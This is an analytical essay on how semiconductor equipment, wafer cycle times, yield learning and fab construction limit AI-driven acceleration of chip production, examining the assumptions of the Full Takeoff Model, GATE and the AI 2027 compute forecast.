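Using a single equipment share for all hardware research also hides the difference between chip design, as at Nvidia, and process research, as at TSMC. Chip designers work mostly with software and computing power, so the equipment share in design might be 10 percent, while in process research it might be 50 percent. These shares are guesses, but at −0.5 they would give ceilings of 100 and 4. The lower ceilings in the table are therefore probably a better starting point for modelling manufacturing, with the 100 applying only to design.

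### How the ceiling weakens the feedback loop

When Forethought multiplies r by the labour share, it treats labour as equally important however much of it there is. This is the case ρ = 0, which has no ceiling. The next table compares it with two negative values of ρ, with the amount of equipment fixed and an equipment share of 30 percent.

| Cognitive labour, relative to today | Research at ρ = 0 | Research at ρ = −0.25 | Research at ρ = −0.5 |
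|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 5 | 4.3 | 3.7 |
| 100 times | 25 | 13 | 7.3 |
| 1,000 times | 126 | 30 | 9.6 |
| 1 million times | 16,000 | 90 | 11 |

The three columns are close together at ten times today's labour, so an industry that gave each engineer a few capable AI assistants would learn very little about which assumption is right. At a thousand times today's labour, the columns differ by more than a factor of ten.

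With a negative ρ, each further doubling of labour adds less to research. If ρ is −0.5 and the starting point is Forethought's 60 percent, the first doubling of labour adds about 0.6 of a doubling in research. Once labour has grown tenfold, the next doubling adds about 0.32, and after a hundredfold rise about 0.13. Forethought's final r of 4 would drop below 1 when cognitive labour reached about 70 times today's level, and the loop would then slow down unless the industry also bought more equipment. At a ρ of −0.25, r would drop below 1 at about 5,000 times today's labour.

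Davidson estimates that an AI researcher as capable as a good human one would do the work of 60 people. Running faster accounts for a factor of ten, working without sleep or leisure for three, and better motivation for two. If the estimate is right, an industry with one such AI for every human researcher would already be close to the seventyfold increase in research labour at which equipment stops the acceleration.

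The ceiling does move when companies buy equipment. Davidson expects the capital in hardware research to grow at the same 17 percent a year as human effort, and faster when AI makes the whole economy grow faster. If equipment doubles every four years, the ceiling roughly doubles too, or a little less once the stepping-on-toes effect comes in. (Davidson applies that effect to researchers and equipment separately before he combines them. It doesn't lower the ceiling for a fixed amount of equipment, but it makes the approach slower. At his rough guess of two thirds for the exponent, a hundred times as much labour counts as about 22 times.)

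Progress could still be fast with a ceiling of 11. In the earlier example, a tenfold rise in yearly research made computation per dollar 7.6 times higher within a year, if nothing else got in the way. But under the ceiling, research could not keep accelerating through more thought alone if the number of pilot lines stayed the same.

### Unlimited engineers and one pilot line

It may help to imagine a foundry with a single pilot line and as many expert AI engineers as it wants.

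On the first day, the AI engineers read every measurement the line has ever produced, including those nobody had time to read. They check each planned run for mistakes before it uses any wafers, reschedule the line so that its busiest tools never sit idle, and cancel runs whose results they can already predict. The foundry then learns more from the same number of wafers. Eventually, though, the engineers have chosen the best use they can think of for every wafer, and another million engineers would add almost nothing.

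On a pilot line, the ceiling is how much faster people could learn from the same tools if planning were perfect. A ceiling of 11 means that one year on the line would yield as much learning as 11 years do now, and Davidson's ceiling of 100 means that it would yield as much as 100 years do.

Some invented numbers illustrate what each would take. If better scheduling and maintenance let the line run 50% more, that would give a factor of 1.5, and if half of today's runs turned out to be unnecessary, that would give a factor of 2. Wafers travel through a fab in batches of about 25, which engineers already split between different settings, and perhaps a cleverer split could test four times as many settings per batch. Together these give a factor of 12. Getting to 100 would take another factor of about eight. Unlimited experts might achieve that by finding kinds of experiment that no one has tried,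 but this would require a different way of doing process research, not just running the present one better.

### Scarce wafers and slow wafers

The pilot line limits research in two ways. It can start only so many wafers a month, and each wafer takes a long time to finish. A second line would double the number of wafers but wouldn't make any of them finish sooner.

The equation has no term for the second limit, the time experiments take. Doubling both equipment and labour raises research by the same proportion whether an experiment lasts a day or a year. Time enters only through the stepping-on-toes effect, where Davidson estimates that thinking a thousand times faster is worth about a factor of ten. That estimate covers only the speed of thought, and faster thinking doesn't shorten an engineer's wait for a wafer.

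The Semiconductor Industry Association, the trade body of American chipmakers, wrote in its 2021 article *Chipmakers Are Ramping Up Production to Address Semiconductor Shortage* that a wafer takes about 12 weeks on average to make, and 14 to 20 weeks on advanced processes. These figures are for production wafers, and a foundry can move research wafers to the front of each queue. But even a prioritised wafer takes a long time to go through an advanced process, because the hundreds of steps themselves take time.

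Suppose each experiment needs 90 days in the fab and 20 days of analysis, and depends on the result of the one before. If AI makes the analysis instant, an experiment takes 90 days instead of 110, so research goes 1.22 times as fast. If better planning also halves the number of experiments, research goes 2.44 times as fast. The table shows a chain of ten such experiments.

| What changes | Time for the chain | Speedup |
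|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,100 days | 1 |
| Analysis is instant | 900 days | 1.22 |
| Five experiments are enough | 450 days | 2.44 |
| Wafers also finish in half the time | 225 days | 4.9 |

If a wafer takes 90 days to process, even a team that got everything right in a single experiment would finish only 12 times as fast. A hundredfold speedup would require completing the entire chain in 11 days.

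Extra equipment can save some of the time. Queues for tools grow steeply as the tools approach full use, so a pilot line with spare tools finishes each wafer sooner, though it uses its equipment less fully. The foundry can also run experiments in parallel, for example by testing ten film thicknesses at once instead of choosing each one after seeing the last result. This saves time but uses more wafers, and it works only where engineers know the options in advance.

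Saving wafers and saving time also conflict. A team learns the most from each wafer by studying every result before choosing the next experiment, but this is the slowest way to work. Launching every experiment at once is the fastest, but it wastes the most wafers. A team with unlimited thinking power could choose the best compromise but would still have to make one.

### A contest between engineers and algorithms

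Lam Research, an American maker of etching and deposition tools, tested how far algorithms can replace experiments. Kanarik, Osowiecki, Lu and colleagues published the result in *Nature* in 2023 as *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development*.

Researchers turned process development into a game. Players had to find the tool settings for a plasma etch, a step in which electrically charged gas cuts a deep, narrow hole into a film. A player chose a recipe (a combination of pressure, power, gas flows and other settings), and a computer simulation returned the depth and shape of the resulting hole. The player kept trying until every measurement was close enough to the target. Each recipe cost a notional $1,000 for the wafer and its measurement, and each batch of recipes cost another $1,000 for use of the tool. The score was the total cost of reaching the target.

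The best human player, a senior engineer, needed $105,000. The algorithms used Bayesian optimisation, which builds a statistical model of how the results depend on the settings and uses it to choose the next recipe. On their own, they beat the senior engineer in fewer than 5 percent of their attempts. They had no built-in knowledge of physics, and there were far too many possible recipes to search without it.

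The algorithms did much better when a person started the work. When an algorithm took over from the senior engineer at the right moment, using the engineer's early results, the cost fell to about half of what the engineer had needed alone. Handing over too early or too late lost some of that saving. People were better at finding roughly the right region, while the algorithms were much cheaper at the fine adjustments near the target.

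A saving of half is evidence that computation can stand in for wafers, though this factor of 2 is below the ceilings above, which run from 4 to 100. The algorithms were far less capable than today's AI systems, which were trained on plasma physics textbooks and could perhaps do the senior engineer's part as well. The factor might be larger if someone repeated the contest now.

The game is easier than a fab in other ways too. A simulator gives the same answer every time, while a real etching chamber drifts as its walls collect residue. The researchers optimised one step at a time, so they did not have to find out how a change to the etch affects a transistor that takes hundreds more steps to complete. The score included cost but not time. This hardly matters for a single etch, because an engineer can process a wafer and examine it under a microscope fairly quickly. The long waits come from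 experiments that need the whole process.

### Short loops and simulation

An optimist about AI could object that experiments take 90 days because human researchers design them to save engineers' time, which is scarce. With abundant AI labour, researchers would break each question into smaller ones that need less time in the fab.

Foundries already run short loops, in which a wafer goes through only the steps under study and engineers then measure the film or cut the wafer open. The experiment might take ten days instead of 90. Unlimited AI engineers could design far more of these loops and combine their results more carefully than people have time to.

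Because short loops are already common, the comparison should start from a mixture of short loops and full runs. Suppose a project needs eight short loops, each with 10 days in the fab and 5 of analysis, and two full runs, each with 90 days in the fab and 20 of analysis, all in sequence. That takes 340 days. Instant analysis cuts it to 260. If simulation then replaces every short loop, only the 180 days of fab time for the full runs remain, and the project is 1.9 times as fast. Removing one of the full runs raises the speedup to 3.8 times. Large gains therefore have to come from the full runs, which are the hardest experiments to replace.

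Engineers need full runs because steps interfere with one another. Heat from a late step can move atoms that an early step placed. A film that looks perfect on a test wafer may peel when another film goes on top. Rare defects may show up only after many complete wafers. A short loop runs only some of the steps, so it misses most of these problems. AI could use more short loops to make the first full run much better, but it would still need that run to find out whether the parts work together.

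Simulation has a similar weakness. It works well where engineers understand the physics and have plenty of measurements to fit, and faster simulation, which TSMC has reported in some of its own work, helps there. But much process research involves new materials and structures, for which few measurements exist, and getting more requires processing wafers. As AI collected more of this data, its simulations would improve, so the share of questions that need a wafer should fall over time. The Full Takeoff Model keeps that share fixed, and may be too pessimistic in this respect.

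One passage in the *Takeoff speeds report* assigns the fixed share of hardware research tasks to computing power rather than to physical capital such as laboratory equipment, which would make the report much more optimistic. The full derivation in its appendix uses physical capital. Computing power would be the right choice if simulation could replace wafers entirely, and the bottleneck would then loosen as fast as the world added chips. Physical capital better describes pilot lines as they are now.

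Some delays come from testing rather than from making the wafer. A foundry's customers want evidence that chips made with a new process will last for years. The usual qualification test runs the chips hot for 1,000 hours, about six weeks, to make failures appear sooner. AI might predict the outcome well enough for engineers to start the next version before the test ends. A customer about to put the chip into millions of phones would probably still wait for the result.

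## How fabs learn to make more working chips

A foundry keeps learning about a process long after customers have accepted it. *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin and Klenow, 1994) reports that as much as 90 percent of a fab's output can be faulty early in a chip's production, and that the failure rate can fall below 10 percent as the fab gains experience. Most of this improvement happens during the yield ramp. A wafer costs about the same to process however many of its chips work, so the cost of each working chip can fall several-fold during the ramp with no change to the design.

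Economists describe the improvement with a learning curve:

cost per chip ∝ (cumulative output)^(−b)

Each time the total number of chips made so far doubles, the cost falls by the same percentage, called the learning rate, which equals 1 − 2^(−b). A learning rate of 20 percent means that b is about 0.32. The formula treats output as the cause of the improvement, but processing more wafers isn't enough to improve a fab, because someone has to work out why the bad chips failed.

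### Volume and experiment

Fabs get much of their evidence about why chips fail from production. Inspection tools scan wafers between steps, testers check the finished chips, and engineers look for patterns in the failures. A ring of failed chips near the edge of every wafer might mean that one etching chamber is badly adjusted.

Processing more wafers lets engineers detect rarer faults. Suppose a fault kills one large processor in a thousand, and each wafer holds 60 processors. The fault then appears about once every 17 wafers. If an engineer makes a change that she believes halves the fault rate, and she can only count dead chips, she needs roughly 400 wafers from before the change and 400 from after it to be reasonably sure. A microscope image of the cause might give her the answer much sooner, and AI could help find and interpret that image.

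Engineers also learn from experiments, such as sending a few wafers through a tool they suspect is faulty. These experiments use up wafers the fab could have sold.

How much AI could shorten a ramp depends on how much fabs learn from production volume and how much from engineers' effort. Adding AI engineers would help more directly if learning came mainly from effort. If it came only from volume, AI would have to learn more from each wafer, because it couldn't make the wafers arrive any faster.

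Hatch and Mowery (1998), in *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, concluded that the learning curve comes from deliberate work to raise yield and cut costs, not incidentally from making more chips. AI could speed up this work, within the limits that wafers and time place on experiments. But they also found that some of the knowledge engineers gain while developing a process is specific to the place where they gained it, so the company loses it when the process moves to a factory. Companies did better when they had a dedicated development line near the factory with the same equipment. An AI system that recorded everything on both lines might lose less knowledge in the move, but it would still have to learn how the factory's machines behave.

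### The most that better yield can add

The simplest yield formula assumes that defects land on a wafer at random and that any defect kills the chip it hits. The chance that a chip escapes them all is then

yield = e^(−area × defect density)

On a process with 0.1 defects per square centimetre, a chip of 8 square centimetres, about the size of Nvidia's H100, has 0.8 defects on average, and 45 percent of such chips have none. Cutting the defect density to 0.05 raises the yield to 67 percent, which gives about 1.5 times as many good chips from the same wafers. Removing every defect would give 2.2 times the original number, which is the most that higher yield can achieve.

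| Defects per square centimetre | Yield of a 1 cm² phone chip | Most that perfect yield could add | Yield of an 8 cm² AI chip | Most that perfect yield could add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 61% | 1.6 times | 2% | 55 times |
| 0.2 | 82% | 1.2 times | 20% | 5 times |
| 0.1 | 90% | 1.1 times | 45% | 2.2 times |
| 0.05 | 95% | 1.05 times | 67% | 1.5 times |

Large AI chips have far more to gain from fewer defects than phone chips do, but the gain of 55 times applies only to a process that is barely ready to make large chips. According to AnandTech's *‘Better Yield on 5nm than 7nm’*, a defect density below 0.5 per square centimetre is usually good, and TSMC's 7-nanometre process, N7, had reached 0.09 only three quarters after volume production began. An 8 square centimetre chip would then have had a yield of 49 percent by the formula, so perfecting the process could at most have about doubled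 output.

The formula probably overstates how many more working chips fabs could gain. Real defects tend to cluster, which leaves more chips free of defects than random scattering would. Designers also plan for defects. An H100 die has 144 blocks of cores, and Nvidia sells the chip with 132 of them switched on, so a defect in one block doesn't necessarily ruin the chip. Nvidia can already sell many of the chips that the formula counts as failures, so fixing their defects would add little to output.

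The packaging step has even less room for improvement. TSMC's CoWoS process joins processors and memory in one package, and *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands* (Chen, 2026) reports a yield above 98 percent. AI could raise output by at most about 2 percent by perfecting that yield.

### What a faster ramp is worth

Suppose a fab processes the same number of wafers every month, and its yield on a large chip rises steadily from 20 percent to 67 percent over two years, then stays there. If AI shortens that rise to one year, the fab makes 27 percent more good chips in the first two years. After that, yield is 67 percent with or without AI, so the gap in total output stops growing. Over five years, the fab makes about 8 percent more good chips with AI than without it.

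Even 8 percent may be too high, because a real fab starts few wafers in the early months, when the difference in yield is largest. If fabs use AI on the next node as well, the gains don't compound. Each node makes 8 percent more chips than it would have without AI, so output is slightly higher but grows at the same rate as before. The extra chips can matter a great deal to a company that is short of them this year, but they make little difference in a model of growth over decades.

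A faster ramp could raise the growth rate indirectly if it let the foundry start sooner on the next process. Hatch and Mowery found that new processes disrupt learning on existing ones, because debugging the new process draws away scarce engineers. AI that did much of the debugging would free up those engineers and some of the wafers they use for tests.

If this shortened the interval between nodes from three years to two and a half, and each node still raised logic density by 23 percent, as A14 should, density would grow 8.6 percent a year instead of 7.1 percent. The difference compounds, and after five or six years it would exceed the 8 percent gain from the faster ramp itself. This only happens if engineers and test wafers are the bottleneck for the next node. If the foundry is waiting for a new scanner or for its customers' designs, a quicker ramp on the current node won't bring the next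 one forward.

### Measured learning rates

For years the standard estimate was that semiconductor costs fall 28 percent with each doubling of output. Irwin and Klenow traced it to a 1983 government report, which had taken it from a 1974 article in *Business Week* and a 1979 study by the US Department of Commerce. The Commerce Department compared average prices with total output between 1964 and 1975. Prices also fall when competitors enter a market and profit margins shrink, so the comparison couldn't isolate the effect of learning.

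Irwin and Klenow used quarterly shipments by 32 companies from 1974 to 1992, covering seven generations of DRAM, the main working memory in computers. They had no data on costs, so they inferred each company's cost from the market price and the company's market share, using a model in which margins shrink as rivals enter the market. The learning rate averaged 20 percent and ranged from 10 to 27 percent across chip types. A company learned about three times as much from making one more chip itself as it did when a rival made one. Experience with one generation helped little with the next, and the effect was marginally significant in only two of the seven generations.

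If fabs lowered costs only by raising yield, then at a 20 percent learning rate, going from 10 to 90 percent yield would take almost ten doublings of cumulative output, or about 900 times as many chips. Yield would then have almost no room left to rise, so later doublings would have to lower costs in other ways, such as cheaper materials or more wafers from each tool.

The 20 percent also includes gains from research that companies did after production started. Irwin and Klenow had no data on that research, so they counted those gains as gains from volume. Separate estimates of the two kinds of gains would be much more useful for predicting the effect of AI.

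Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues (2026), in *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector*, studied foundries, which make most AI processors. They used 17,089 responses to an industry survey that asked chip designers what they paid for wafers between 2004 and 2019. The survey covers about a fifth of the wafers that foundries made for companies without their own fabs, and the researchers left out memory chips. Their estimate of learning depends almost entirely on whose output they count as experience.

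| Output that counts as experience | Learning rate | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| The foundry's own wafers on the same technology | 4.5% | 3.6–5.4% |
| Also its wafers on other technologies | 12.4% | 6.3–18.1% |
| Also foreign foundries' wafers on the same technology | 22.3% | 16.4–27.9% |

Prices of 90-nanometre wafers show why. In Taiwan and Japan, prices started high and fell quickly. China entered later at a much lower price, which then fell slowly. Judged by their own output alone, China's foundries seem to have learned very little, but the same prices fit a high learning rate if the foundries had already learned from Taiwan and Japan before they started.

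China's low entry price could have other causes. The researchers adjusted for wages and for subsidies that stayed constant over time, but they say they can't rule out extra subsidies in the first years of production. They also couldn't identify individual foundries, so they treated each country as a single producer. They note that the spillovers may include better tools, which every foundry can buy from suppliers such as ASML. Such gains are general technical progress and might have come just as quickly if the foundries had made fewer chips.

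Both studies arrive at around 20 percent, but they probably measure different kinds of learning. Memory makers sell working chips, so their prices reflect yield. Foundries sell wafers, and their customers bear much of the risk that chips on the wafer won't work. In one contract, TSMC promised a yield of at least 65 percent on the first 300 wafers. The estimate by Goldberg and colleagues therefore seems to reflect cheaper wafers more than higher yields. Yields were already good in most of their sample. From 2005 to 2008, the years when the survey asked about yields, customers reported yields above 75 percent on 89 percent of orders from Taiwan, so yields on those orders could rise by at most a third.

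### Fab learning inside the models

In both the Full Takeoff Model and *GATE*, only research improves chips, so fabs don't get better by processing more wafers. GATE's adjustment cost makes it cheaper to add a given number of chips when the world already owns more of them, which slightly resembles learning from production. But the extra cost depends only on how fast the stock is growing, so it doesn't fall when growth is steady, however many chips the industry has produced.

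The models include fab learning only as part of the historical growth in computation per dollar, to which Davidson fitted r. They therefore treat it as a return to research, with the same exponent as transistor improvements.

An r of 5.2 exaggerates what more research can do for yield. It implies a 37-fold gain for each doubling of research, and yield can supply no more than a factor of two or so of that. Yield can't explain much of the past growth either. Computation per dollar rose about 88-fold between 2006 and 2022 on Davidson's figures. If typical yields had doubled over the same period, which is a generous assumption, they would account for 15 percent of that growth in logarithmic terms, or about 0.8 of the 5.2. More likely, yields fell with each new node and then recovered, adding almost nothing over the whole period.

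Learning that makes wafers cheaper has no such ceiling, but models that include only research may still overstate the effect of research, because research spending and chip output rose together for decades. If cumulative wafer output grew 10 percent a year and b were 0.32, for example, volume alone would have lowered costs by about 3 percent a year. That is a ninth of the growth Davidson measured, and removing it would lower r from 5.2 to about 4.6. This correction is small compared with the other doubts about r, but it matters more if AI multiplies research tenfold while the number of wafers hardly changes, because that ninth of the growth would not speed up.

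Adding a learning curve to the models would also add a feedback loop, since cheaper chips sell in larger numbers and making more of them lowers the cost further. This loop is too weak to accelerate by itself. At constant spending, it would accelerate only if b were above 1, just as the research loop requires r above 1. A b above 1 means a learning rate above 50 percent, and the highest estimate that Irwin and Klenow cite from earlier research is 36 percent, for one type of memory chip in the late 1980s.

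### What TSMC reports about N2 and A14

TSMC doesn't publish learning rates, but it compares the defect density of each new process with that of earlier ones at the same stage. In April 2025 it showed that N2 had fewer defects two quarters before mass production than N3, N5 and N7 had at that point, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC discloses N2 defect density*. This was a good result for TSMC's first node to use nanosheet transistors, in which the gate completely surrounds thin layers of silicon. The earlier nodes used fins, which the gate covers on three sides.

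N2's lead over N5 is doubtful. The same article describes N2's curve as starting above N5's and then falling steeply, much like N3's, and calls N5's early improvement the fastest of all. TechPowerUp, citing the Taiwanese outlet Ctee, describes N2 as comparable to the 5-nanometre family and better than the 7- and 3-nanometre processes. N2 probably did clearly better than N3 and about as well as N5, TSMC's best earlier ramp.

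On the same slide, TSMC named production volume and product variety as the main drivers of improvement. Different products expose different weaknesses in a process. N2 had more tape-outs (finished designs sent to the foundry for manufacture) than earlier nodes at the same stage, because phone and data-centre customers adopted it together. The account in Tom's Hardware doesn't mention AI.

These comparisons are hard to interpret because TSMC lines up its nodes by calendar time, which doesn't account for differences in volume. If defect density fell 20 percent with every doubling of wafers processed, a node that had processed twice as many wafers by a given date would have a 20 percent lower defect density, even if its engineers learned no more from each wafer than before. A chart of defect density against wafers processed would separate the effect of volume from the effect of learning more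 per wafer.

A14 also seems to be doing well. Shilov (2026) reports in *TSMC confirms significant yield and performance improvements in A14 update* that it is progressing faster than N2 did at this stage of development. TSMC says in *Optimized for Mobile and AI* that A14's yield performance is ahead of schedule, but this compares A14 with TSMC's own plan, which may have been cautious. Neither statement gives a defect density to use in the yield formula.

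AI may well have helped A14, since TSMC's engineers had better AI tools while developing it than they had for N2. But experience with N2 is an obvious rival explanation. A14 is TSMC's second generation of nanosheet transistors, so its engineers could build on years of learning how nanosheets fail on N2. The company says it is drawing on its experience of adjusting nanosheet designs and the manufacturing process to suit each other.

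Research on learning gives this explanation mixed support. The memory data from 1974 to 1992 showed little carry-over between generations, which counts against it. Goldberg and colleagues, using data from foundries, estimated that making a wafer on one technology adds about 18 percent as much experience with a second technology as making a wafer on the second would. A foundry that had made a great many N2 and N3 wafers would then start A14 with a lot of useful experience. Their data are more recent and come from the same kind of company as TSMC, so they deserve more weight here.

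TSMC's history also points to experience as an explanation for A14's lead over N2. AnandTech reported in 2020 that N5 had a lower defect density than N7 at the same stage of development. N5, like A14, kept the basic transistor type of the node before it, and TSMC achieved the lower defect density with much weaker AI tools than it has today. N3 also kept the fin design but did worse than N5, so experience doesn't guarantee a better ramp. Still, a new node could beat its predecessor well before modern AI, so A14's lead is weak evidence of an AI speedup.

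Memory makers have also reported faster ramps. The American company Micron told investors in September 2025 that its newest DRAM process, 1-gamma, had reached mature yields 50 percent faster than the previous generation. Micron uses AI widely in its fabs, but this compares 1-gamma with only one earlier process, and 1-gamma was also Micron's first DRAM process to use extreme ultraviolet light, which can replace several patterning steps with one and so leaves fewer chances for defects.

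The size of the improvement is also ambiguous. If the earlier ramp took 24 months, "50 percent faster" could mean 16 months or 12. Even if it meant 12 and AI caused the entire improvement, the fab would make about 8 percent more good chips over five years, as in the example above of a halved ramp.

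## How fast fabs and tools can be added

Once most of a fab's chips work, a foundry needs more wafers to make many more working chips, and that usually requires new tools and new buildings. The speed at which the industry can add them limits the chip production loop, and the models differ widely in how they represent it.

### Growth after a surge in demand

In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson assumes that governments and big companies will eventually "wake up" to the economic value of AI and want as many chips as they can get. After that, the limit is how fast manufacturers can expand, not what buyers will pay. He guesses that chip output would then grow at a continuously compounded rate of 22 percent a year, which means it would rise 25 percent in a year and double in just over three years.

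No industry has expanded in quite those circumstances, so Davidson looked at some that came close.

| Comparison | Growth per year | Davidson's reservation |
|---|---|---|
| Semiconductor revenue | 6% (2012–20), 18% (2018–20) | Demand would be much higher after the surge |
| TSMC's revenue | 14% (2011–21), 29% (2019–21) | TSMC could hire experts from its rivals |
| Munitions output in the Second World War | 20–45% | Chips have a much more complex supply chain |
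| Fab construction | 14–35% | Assumes that the number of fabs doubles in the time it takes to build one |

He gave the first row little weight. From the other three he took rough ranges of 15 to 30, 20 to 30 and 10 to 25 percent, and averaged their midpoints. He would be surprised if the true figure were below 10 or above 40 percent.

Only the munitions comparison involves a real emergency, but much of that growth came from converting existing factories, and a car plant can't become an advanced fab. The problem with the TSMC comparison is that revenue can grow without more wafers. Davidson argued that TSMC's revenue growth was mostly real output, since its capital spending was growing 35 percent a year. But TSMC's annual reports show that its revenue rose from about $76 billion in 2022 to $90 billion in 2024 while its wafer shipments fell from 15.3 million to 12.9 million. Revenue rose because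 customers were buying more of the expensive, advanced wafers. The wafer count understates the work TSMC did, since advanced wafers need more processing, and the comparison starts from a boom year. Still, a model that uses revenue to measure physical output could be badly wrong over a few years.

### What a richer economy does to chip output

The simulation splits the 22 percent into two parts. World output grows 3 percent a year, and the share of it spent on computing grows 19 percent a year until it reaches a tenth of world output, or about $10 trillion. Reaching that level would take about 13 years, starting from the $550 billion that the whole semiconductor industry earned when Davidson was writing.

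AI affects chip output through the first part. None of the three production equations in the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* is for fabs, so AI increases the number of chips only by making the whole economy bigger. Davidson calculates the contribution as

growth added by AI = 0.5 × share of cognitive tasks automated × growth of effective computing power

He uses 0.5 because he assigns the other half of the economy's tasks to capital. If effective computing power grows at 100 percent a year, AI has to automate 45 percent of cognitive tasks before it adds as much to chip output as the 22 percent from rising human investment. In hardware research, AI matches rising human investment once it automates 25 percent of cognitive tasks, partly because capital does fewer of the tasks.

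Davidson made this choice deliberately. He assumes that companies would concentrate advanced AI on software and chip research rather than on building or enlarging fabs. He also makes what he calls a "bold assumption" that chip prices stay constant, so more spending always buys more chips. Under these assumptions, if AI made the world twice as rich by automating office work, and people kept spending the same share of their income on computing, the simulation would produce twice as many chips even though AI had done nothing to help build a fab. In reality, much of the extra money would push up prices at first. On the other hand, the simulation can't represent a company that puts a million AI engineers to work on planning fabs.

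*GATE* also leaves out any effect of automation on the adjustment cost of expanding at a given speed, although AI does make its planner richer. The model has no construction time either, so a planner who pays enough gets the chips straight away.

### The production delay

By default, the Full Takeoff Model assumes that better chips go on sale one year after the hardware research that improves their computation per dollar. Davidson's optimistic value for this delay is zero, for new designs that existing production lines can make. His cautious value is 2.5 years, roughly the time needed to build a fab.

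The one-year delay is an average over improvements that need a new fab and improvements that don't. If the first kind took 2.5 years and the second took no time, a one-year average would mean that 40 percent of improvements needed a new fab. That may be reasonable for chips as a whole, but the delay for a new process node should be close to the cautious value or above it.

Davidson agreed with a reader's suggestion that a rapid series of hardware gains would lengthen the delay, because toolmakers would have to build factories before the foundries could fill theirs. As an invented example, suppose a toolmaker needs 18 months to extend its factory and 12 months to build the first extra tools, and the foundry then needs 9 months to install and test them. The new fab would start work after 39 months, even if the foundry put up the building in the meantime. AI could shorten the total only by speeding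 up at least one of these three steps, all of which are mostly physical.

The model has no separate parameter for the time it takes to mass-produce the new chips. Each year's production adds to the existing stock, so Davidson expects new chips to take months or years after the delay to supply much of the world's computing power.

### The AI 2027 forecast

AI 2027 is a scenario, published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, in which AI systems take over AI research and become superintelligent by the end of 2027. Its supplement on chips, *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), covers supply in more detail than the economic models do. It predicts that the world's stock of AI computing power will grow by a factor of 2.25 a year, from the equivalent of 10 million H100s in March 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027. Dean expects chips to do 1.35 times as much computation per unit of area each year,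 and manufacturers to produce 1.65 times as much chip area.

Dean expected TSMC's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to limit output until 2027. Companies such as SK Hynix make HBM by stacking DRAM chips. Output of both packaging and HBM had grown about 2.5 times between 2023 and 2024. For later years, TSMC had announced packaging growth of 1.6 times a year, and SK Hynix was projecting a similar rise in demand for HBM. Dean guessed that companies would beat these plans and double capacity each year, but that the work would get harder, for instance as memory stacks went from 8 layers to 12 and then 16. Dividing 2 by 1.2 for the added difficulty gives roughly his 1.65.

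Wafers were not yet a limit in his forecast, because AI chips used at most 3 percent of TSMC's 5- and 3-nanometre lines in 2023. He expected wafers to become a limit after 2027 and to slow the growth of chip output to about 1.25 times a year. This equals Davidson's 22 percent after converting the units. The match is encouraging, but both figures are judgements, not measurements of how fast fabs can grow when demand for chips is high.

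AI hardly affects chip supply in the forecast. It helps companies design specialised chips in 2027, which raises the average chip's performance for its area to 2.4 times an H100's, 9 percent more than the 2.2 times expected on the earlier trend. Yet Dean expects the leading AI company to be able to run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI by the end of that year, each thinking 50 times as fast as a person. He attributes the small gain partly to companies using their automated researchers mostly for other things. Construction time also limits how much AI could increase supply in 2027, since most fabs that produce chips that year were already under construction when he wrote.

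Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* extends the projections to 2031, but it draws heavily on Dean's work, so its figures aren't an independent estimate of how fast supply can grow.

### New wafers and reallocated wafers

Epoch AI's *AI chip production* estimates that the total AI computing power available from all major chip designers has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022. Most of this growth didn't require the semiconductor industry to expand, so it doesn't show that the industry can expand far faster than 22 percent a year.

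In Dean's figures, yearly production of AI chips rises from the equivalent of 2 million H100s in 2023 to 60 million in 2027, a factor of 30. Part of this growth comes from chip area, which rises from 3 million H100-sized chips to 25 million, and the rest comes from better chips. He estimates that wafer capacity grows about 15 percent a year.

| Source of growth, 2023 to 2027 | Multiplies AI chip output by | Share of the growth (logarithmic) |
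|---|---|---|
| More computation per unit of chip area | 3.6 | 38% |
| More of the existing wafers used for AI chips | 4.8 | 46% |
| New wafer capacity | 1.75 | 16% |

Any gain from yield would fall in the middle row. Only the last row measures how fast the industry builds, and its value is by far the smallest. TSMC can switch a production line from phone processors to AI processors in months if the two use the same process, but building a new line takes years.

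Reallocation has to end at some point, though Dean's own numbers leave more room than his forecast suggests. An AI share of 3 percent in 2023 would reach only about 14 percent in 2027 if it grew as the table implies, and he mentions a cautious upper limit of 40 percent. One reason wafers might still hold back AI chips soon after 2027 is that the 3 percent covers two process generations, and a designer can't move freely between them. Nvidia's Blackwell chips use the older generation, and Dean expected their successor, Rubin, to use the 3-nanometre process. The 3-nanometre lines could fill up while the older ones still had space.

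The same caution applies to TSMC's plan to more than double its 2-nanometre capacity in 2027. That capacity was growing from almost nothing, so the doubling shows how fast TSMC can fill fabs it started building years earlier. Its total advanced capacity grows much more slowly.

Memory makers have also increased HBM output largely by reallocating DRAM wafers from ordinary memory. Micron said in 2024 that HBM needs about three times as many wafers as standard memory for the same number of bits, so each wafer moved to HBM reduces the total supply of memory. The 2.5-fold growth in HBM output in one year is therefore weak evidence of how fast the memory industry could grow if it had no ordinary DRAM left to displace.

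Packaging growth is closer to real expansion, because TSMC had to add lines to achieve its 2.5-fold growth. But packaging lines are quicker to equip than a leading-edge fab, because they print much coarser patterns and don't need extreme ultraviolet scanners. A model that applied packaging's growth rate to wafers would therefore overestimate how fast wafer capacity can grow.

### How long a fab takes to build

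Construction times vary widely between countries. Exyte, an engineering company that builds fabs, has published average times, which fansink copied into the industry forum thread *Building A Chipmaking Fab In The US Costs Twice As Much*. The table adds two growth rates. The first uses Davidson's assumption that the number of fabs doubles in the time it takes to build one. The second assumes that each year the industry starts one new fab for every four it already runs.

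| Location | Construction time | Growth if fabs double in that time | Growth with one start a year per four fabs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 19 months | 44% | 19% |
| Singapore and Malaysia | 23 months | 36% | 18% |
| Europe | 34 months | 24% | 16% |
| United States | 38 months | 22% | 15% |

Davidson calls his assumption aggressive, and the last column shows why. Construction time is a delay, which doesn't by itself set a rate of growth. Doubling the number of fabs in 19 months would mean starting as many new fabs today as the industry already has. With a steady rate of starts, growth follows from

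growth = starts per existing fab × e^(−growth × construction time)

because the fabs that open this year are the ones companies started when the industry was smaller. Halving the construction time from the American figure to the Taiwanese one raises growth only from 15 to 19 percent. Even if fabs appeared instantly, growth would be 25 percent, the rate at which companies start them.

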